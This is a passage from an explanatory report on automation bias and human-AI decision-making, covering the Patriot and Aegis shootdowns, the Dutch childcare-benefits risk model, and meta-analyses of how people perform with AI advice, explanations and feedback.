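The board recommended fixing the IFF system, sharing more information between air-defence systems, and giving operators more control through changes to software, displays and training. Hawley reached similar conclusions. He argued that designers had automated what they could and left the rest to crews without checking whether crews could do it. Training relied on "rote drills", and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said in a briefing soon after the shootings that officers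 had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. Bainbridge had described this kind of skill loss 20 years earlier.

More human control could also lead to deaths if it slowed the response to real missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but it didn't fire again at all during the campaign. Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles needed intercepting, because units often have too little time to ask for permission.

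The Army later tried some of the remedies in an operational test, with updated Patriot software and a larger command team that had a better view of the airspace. Friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, so the new software and command team were not enough by themselves. But the crews had been poorly trained for the test, and the result doesn't show whether the redesign was inadequate or the crews hadn't learned to use it.

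### How much of the Patriot analysis is hindsight?

Much of the criticism is based on problems people had noticed before the war. The encrypted IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned about the risks of automated air defence. After the shootings, a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

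This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the findings on classification and training as hindsight, but it gives weaker support to the rest of the analysis. Hawley based his paper on general research about automation, so he is unlikely to have foreseen that an order to prepare the launchers would fire one. He is also judging his own prediction. After an accident, people notice the warnings that came true, but nobody opens an inquiry when a system works safely despite experts' warnings.

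### Does the Navy's Aegis show that organisation matters more?

The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as the US Army's Patriot. Both can classify a radar track automatically, alert a person to a threat, or fire unless someone intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses this similarity to argue that organisations shape automation bias. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy has several qualified sailors identify a track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and warns them in training that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may not be working.

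The comparison shows that two organisations can give people very different instructions for similar technology, but not which instructions cause fewer accidents, because CSET doesn't compare accident rates. The two systems also worked in different conditions, and Patriot crews in Iraq were mainly watching for ballistic missiles.

The training manual that is one of CSET's main pieces of evidence about the Navy is less cautious than it first appears. Under its instructions, if time is short and there is no correct IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that instruction could also have fired on the Tornado. The manual dates from 1991, after the Navy's own worst failure with Aegis, so it is poor evidence of how the Navy trained its crews before that failure.

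That failure came in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. This was the opposite of the Patriot crews' error, which was to accept wrong information from their system. CSET acknowledges that an organisation that favours human judgment can still have a disaster, especially under stress.

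Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more weight on how the military buys software. Contractors for both systems largely fixed the design before users could test it, and by then major changes were difficult. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on Aegis, recalls arguing for a display that would show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, the crew had to compare altitude readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during combat.

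Another possible explanation for the crew's mistake is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reused its old number for an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received an accurate report about the wrong aircraft, which was descending. Both explanations involve poor observability, but they would require different changes to the display.

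Ding tries to guard against hindsight by citing a government audit that criticised how the Navy tested Aegis, based on interviews that ended about three months before the shootdown. The audit is good evidence that testing was unrealistic, but not that a missing climb indicator misled the crew. That claim depends much more on Jaffe's recollection.

The official investigation could easily have missed a design fault. Ding notes that the 153-page report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. He argues that military boards usually consist of operators who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. An inquiry focused on the crew can establish what they did wrong, but the absence of design faults from its report doesn't show that the design was sound.

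Ding's cases have the missing-denominator problem described earlier. He examines three accidents involving software developed in this way, and one success, a tool for planning flights out of Kabul in 2021 whose developers worked closely with its users. He doesn't count the systems contractors built in the older way that never had a serious accident. The Patriot and Aegis cases also don't separate the effects of organisation from those of technology, because the two services differed in their missions, training and displays. A simulator study could separate them by showing crews the same misleading tracks while varying the display and the instructions independently.

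### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare. According to the data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about 583,000 households received this benefit. Thousands of families lost their benefits between 2004 and 2019. According to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021), a parliamentary commission called their treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021.

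Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax office used a model to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate. An official then reviewed the selected applications by hand. A report published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, states that the official's conclusion determined how much the office paid. The official therefore still made the decision, but the model provided no reason for selecting the application.

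Under the benefit rules, a small mistake could then leave parents with a large debt. For years, the tax office and the courts interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year.

Biased selection can do harm even if reviewers treat every file alike. In an invented example, two groups of families make small mistakes equally often, but the model selects three times as many applications from group B as from group A for review. Within each group, the model is no better than chance at finding mistakes.

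| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Families that made a small mistake | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications selected for review | 200 | 600 |
| Mistakes found | 20 | 60 |

Three-quarters of the mistakes that reviewers find come from group B, so the office's records seem to justify more suspicion of group B. A reviewer can clear an innocent family but can't correct the imbalance, because she never sees the applications that the model didn't flag. The office would have to review a random sample of all applications to discover that the two groups make mistakes equally often.

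The harm depends on the repayment rules as well as the model. If each of the 80 families repays €300 for its mistake, the total is €24,000. If each repays a full year's benefit of €9,000, the total is €720,000. Switching from the second rule to the first would cut the total by almost 97% without changing the model, though group B would still repay three-quarters of the remainder.

The official findings are strongest on discrimination. The data-protection authority concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax office should have removed records of dual nationality in 2014, but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. This judgment doesn't depend on hindsight, because the tax office had missed the 2014 deadline. The finding supports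 Herrmann's proposal to make fairness to people outside the system a design principle.

Observability was also poor, since reviewers didn't know why they were looking at a file. The data-protection authority investigated whether the tax office had used personal data lawfully, so its findings don't show how reviewers would have decided with an explanation. If they had learned that nationality had raised a family's score, some might have objected, while others might have become more suspicious of the family. The tax office stopped using the model in July 2020 because the model broke data-protection rules, but that decision doesn't show how many wrong repayments it had caused. The model can't have caused the earliest cases, because the tax office began using it in 2013, years after the first families had lost their benefits.

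## What pooled analyses of many studies find

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect and identify the conditions under which it changes. To compare studies that used different scales, researchers convert each result to an effect size, which here means the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 is a gain of 5 percentage points. Heterogeneity is how much the true effect differs between studies. When it is high, the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular tool.

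### People with AI compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so the analysis can test for complementarity, which most of the field trials could not.

People with AI did much better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score about 6 points higher than people alone and about 2 points lower than the better of the two. The table shows how the second comparison changed with the task and with whether people or AI were better at it.

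| Experiments | Effect size against the better of people or AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Decision-support tools belong in the second row, which shows a clear loss. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance because it comes from only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

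Whether people or the AI were better at the task alone made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same screen and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

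Another explanation is that an AI's mistakes are easier to see in some tasks than in others. Someone who doubts a bird label can look at the picture again, but a fake review may contain no visible sign that it is fake. The task and people's skill at it varied together in these experiments, so training people until they outperform the AI might bring smaller gains than the table suggests.

The effects also vary widely around the average loss. About 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. A later reanalysis of the same data estimated the standard deviation of the true effects at about 1.1. If those effects follow a bell curve around the average of −0.23, roughly four in ten are positive. A hospital can't infer from the average that its own doctors would do worse than its tool alone.

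Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals are more likely to publish studies in which people with AI outperform unaided people, so the average gain of 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of people alone and AI alone. But they used the same results to decide which was better. When the two are about equally good, this favours whichever scored higher by chance, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is.

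The experiments barely tested the design principles. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, as function allocation recommends. They produced a small gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87.

The studies also predate current models, since the search ended in June 2023, three months after the release of GPT-4. Better models outperform people more often, as the AI did on average in the trial by Everett and colleagues. In the pooled experiments, people gained more when the AI was better than they were (0.74 over working alone) but fell further behind the best available result. If that pattern holds, newer tools will help clinicians more but make complementarity harder to reach.

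The right comparison depends on what the organisation is free to do. State law did not allow the Colorado child-protection agency to base decisions on a score alone, so it needed to know whether teams did better with the score than without it. A company that could fully automate a task would need to know whether people working with the AI did better than the AI alone. Even if they did not, Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth keeping if they prevent a few very serious errors, a benefit that may not show up in average accuracy.

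### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the average result is so poor partly because most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reviewed the 74 papers and recorded how each experiment worked. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

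The table gives their estimates of the effect relative to whichever performed better, people or AI. The last column gives the probability that feedback makes a difference, assuming even odds before seeing the data.

| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback | Probability that feedback matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 | 70% |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 | 96% |
| Without AI explanations | −0.14 | −0.02 | 37% |

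Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to check them against the AI's record. For example, a radiologist who sees the AI highlight a shadow and later learns that the shadow was harmless can start to discount similar highlights. If the radiologist never learns the result, the highlight may only make the AI more convincing.

The best-supported figure is the loss when people had explanations but no feedback (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). The gain when people had both is much less certain, because its interval runs from −0.18 to +0.48. The estimate of that gain comes from 24 effect sizes in no more than five papers.

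With so few papers, almost anything else they have in common could explain the gain. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) accounts for three of the seven tasks. Its researchers chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, which makes complementarity easier to achieve with or without feedback. People and AI together outperformed either alone, but explanations didn't add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right.

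Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives by repeating the analysis, adding in turn each study feature that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The direction of the result didn't change. This is somewhat reassuring, but adding one feature at a time can't separate the effects of several features that occur together in the same few papers. None of the 74 studies tested the claim directly by randomly assigning some participants to receive feedback and others to receive none.

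In three of the studies, which had results for each trial, participants gradually moved towards the better-performing AI if they had informative signals about it, and otherwise did not. This supports the idea that people learn whom to trust. However, moving towards a better AI can at most make a person perform as well as it does. To do better than the AI, the person has to learn which of its answers to reject.

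Berger and colleagues add that their estimate may be too low, because most papers report average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before people had learned anything. They may be right, but feedback could also help much less at work, where it tends to arrive late or not at all. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback helps most when it is accurate and prompt.

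### Explanations add little on average

A better test of explanations compares people who received them with people who had the same AI without them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) that included either this comparison or an unaided control group. All the studies used classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is genuine. They compared separate groups of participants, so no one had practised the task with a different version of the tool.

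People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help (effect size 0.52), but nearly all of that benefit came from the advice. The effect size of adding explanations to the advice was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), or about 1 percentage point if the standard deviation is 10 percentage points.

Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or dropping participants after the fact. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, which could be due to chance.

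The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Showing which features of the case had influenced the AI gave a gain of 0.11, showing similar cases gave 0.07, and showing what would have changed the AI's answer gave −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task, so the same type may help with one task and hinder another.

These results suggest that showing an explanation on the screen isn't enough to meet the principle of observability. They aren't evidence against the principle itself, because it also covers other information, such as the age of a blood test. The studies measured accuracy, not whether explanations serve other purposes, such as letting a family challenge a decision.

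Haag's results are also relevant to the claim that explanations help a lot with feedback and do harm without it. If that were true, their effect should vary widely between studies. Haag found moderate variation, most of which disappeared when he removed five of the 68 estimates. But those five could have come from studies with feedback, or too few studies may have given feedback for a difference to show. He also excluded experiments that explained the AI's answer only after the task, when people might learn most from the explanation.

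Romeo and Conti (2025) reached a similar view in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They found that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often don't improve their accuracy or stop them from following wrong advice. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could even increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Getting people to check the advice for themselves looked more promising. Romeo and Conti selected studies that dealt with over-reliance, so their review can't show how common it is compared with under-reliance.

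### Simultaneous and sequential review

A meta-analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues examined the order in which clinicians use AI advice and their own judgment. According to Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, which appears to describe the same meta-analysis, adds that the clinicians' expertise also affected the results.

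The finding matches the small advantage that Everett and colleagues' AI-first group had on diagnosis and next steps. It seems to conflict with designers' advice to ask people for their own judgment before showing the AI's, to reduce over-reliance. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje and colleagues, 2026) shows how both can be true. Delaying the AI's answer and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

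Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on which is usually right, the person or the tool. Suppose a clinician and a tool disagree in 30 cases. She sides with the tool 60% of the time if she sees its advice straight away and 40% of the time if she judges first, whether or not the tool is right.

| Right decisions in the 30 disagreements | Advice shown straight away | Clinician judges first |
|---|---|---|
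| Tool right in 20, clinician in 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Tool right in 10, clinician in 20 | 14 | 16 |

Simultaneous review performs better in the first row and worse in the second, although the clinician behaves the same way in both. If most of the 52 studies used an AI that was better than the clinicians, simultaneous review would perform better overall even if it made people less critical. A hospital whose tool does badly on some patients could reasonably choose the other order for those patients.

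"Sequential" can also describe different arrangements. A radiologist might read a scan and then see the AI's opinion, or the AI might sort the scans first and pass on only the suspicious ones. Results from the second arrangement are poor evidence about whether radiologists should form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, because the radiologists never see the scans the AI holds back.

### Which features go with success in hospitals?

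Two older reviews examined which features distinguish the decision-support systems that succeed in clinical trials. Both mainly covered reminders, alerts and other systems with fixed rules. *Improving Clinical Practice Using Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 70 trials, 68% of which reported a significant improvement in clinical practice. *Features of Effective Computerised Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analysed 162 randomised trials.

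| Feature | Kawamoto and colleagues | Roshanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advice appears automatically as part of the workflow | Strongest predictor of success | Not among the significant predictors |
| Advice appears inside electronic charts or ordering systems | Not among the main results | Lower odds of success (odds ratio 0.37) |
| Clinicians must give a reason for overriding advice | Some support from direct experiments | Higher odds of success (11.2) |
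| Patients receive advice too | Some support from direct experiments | Higher odds of success (2.8) |
| The system's developers ran the trial | Not among the main results | Higher odds of success (4.4) |

Kawamoto and colleagues also found that systems were more likely to improve practice if they recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient, gave advice at the time and place of the decision, and used a computer. Of the 32 systems that had these three features and gave advice automatically, 30 improved practice. Slightly fewer than half of the others did.

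The reviews disagree most about workflow. Kawamoto and colleagues' evidence supports building advice into the software that doctors already use, so that they don't have to look for it. But Roshanov and colleagues found that advice inside that software was less likely to work. One possible reason is that the earlier trials compared automatic advice with systems that doctors had to remember to consult, while in the later trials an automatic alert often competed with many others on the same screen. Penda's experience fits both findings, since clinicians often skipped the version they had to ask for advice, and the automatic version needed repeated changes to limit its alerts.

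The result for requiring clinicians to give a reason for an override is the most striking and the least precise. If half the systems without this feature succeed, an odds ratio of 11.2 implies that 92% of systems with it succeed, but the confidence interval corresponds to a range of 66% to 98%. Success in these trials often meant that clinicians did what the system recommended. Making it harder to refuse would raise that measure even if some recommendations were wrong, so the finding doesn't justify demanding a written reason for overriding an unreliable sepsis alert.

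These comparisons can also make a useless feature look valuable, much as attentive teams could make the TREWS alert look effective. This would happen if developers who test their own systems report more successes than outsiders do and also include the feature more often. Roshanov and colleagues accounted for who ran each trial, but couldn't adjust for things trial reports leave out, such as how well a hospital trained its staff.

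Counting trials as successes or failures adds another problem. Suppose two systems each raise the share of patients who get the right treatment from 50% to 58%. The difference would almost certainly be statistically significant in a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, but probably not in one with 200 in each group. The same benefit would then count once as a success and once as a failure. If the larger trials were also the ones with automatic alerts, the alerts would wrongly appear to explain the different results.

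The direct experiments that Kawamoto and colleagues cite avoid most of these difficulties because they compared the same system with and without a feature. Haag's comparison of AI with and without explanations has the same advantage. A few such experiments are more useful to a designer than many trials that each compared a different system with usual care.

### How closely do the pooled studies resemble real decisions?

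In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) review the tasks researchers use to study reliance on AI and argue that the research largely overlooks realistic decision-making. Berger and colleagues' records of the 74 papers support this claim. All 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings rather than routine work, and nine in ten came from single-session experiments. In every case, participants had only one task to attend to.

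These conditions leave out much of what sociotechnical design covers. An experiment in which one person judges 30 hotel reviews has no handovers or night shifts, and nobody else has to act on the decision. Raees and colleagues also conclude that people need to engage with advice to rely on it well, and that this takes effort. A paid participant with nothing else to do can make that effort more easily than a nurse with twelve patients.

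As with written cases, the unrealistic setting could bias the pooled results in either direction, because clinicians at work often know things the AI doesn't but have less time to check its advice.

In the pooled experiments, people gained from AI advice when they made fewer errors than the AI. The judge in the Dane County bail trial made fewer errors than the tool but did not gain from its advice. One judge can't overturn a pattern from 106 experiments, but the case shows that the pattern may not hold in a real court.

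Reviews limited to health care cover studies with more realistic tasks but similar gaps in what they measure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported benefits when clinicians worked with AI, but they usually measured performance on a short task rather than patient outcomes. The studies also focused mainly on diagnosis, and fewer examined treatment or triage.

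Evidence on current language models is even weaker. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with these models and described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. They recommend trials at several hospitals, within clinicians' normal workflows, that prioritize measuring safety and errors. If such trials also randomly varied one design feature, such as feedback or the order of advice, a later meta-analysis could compare designs without relying on differences between unrelated studies.
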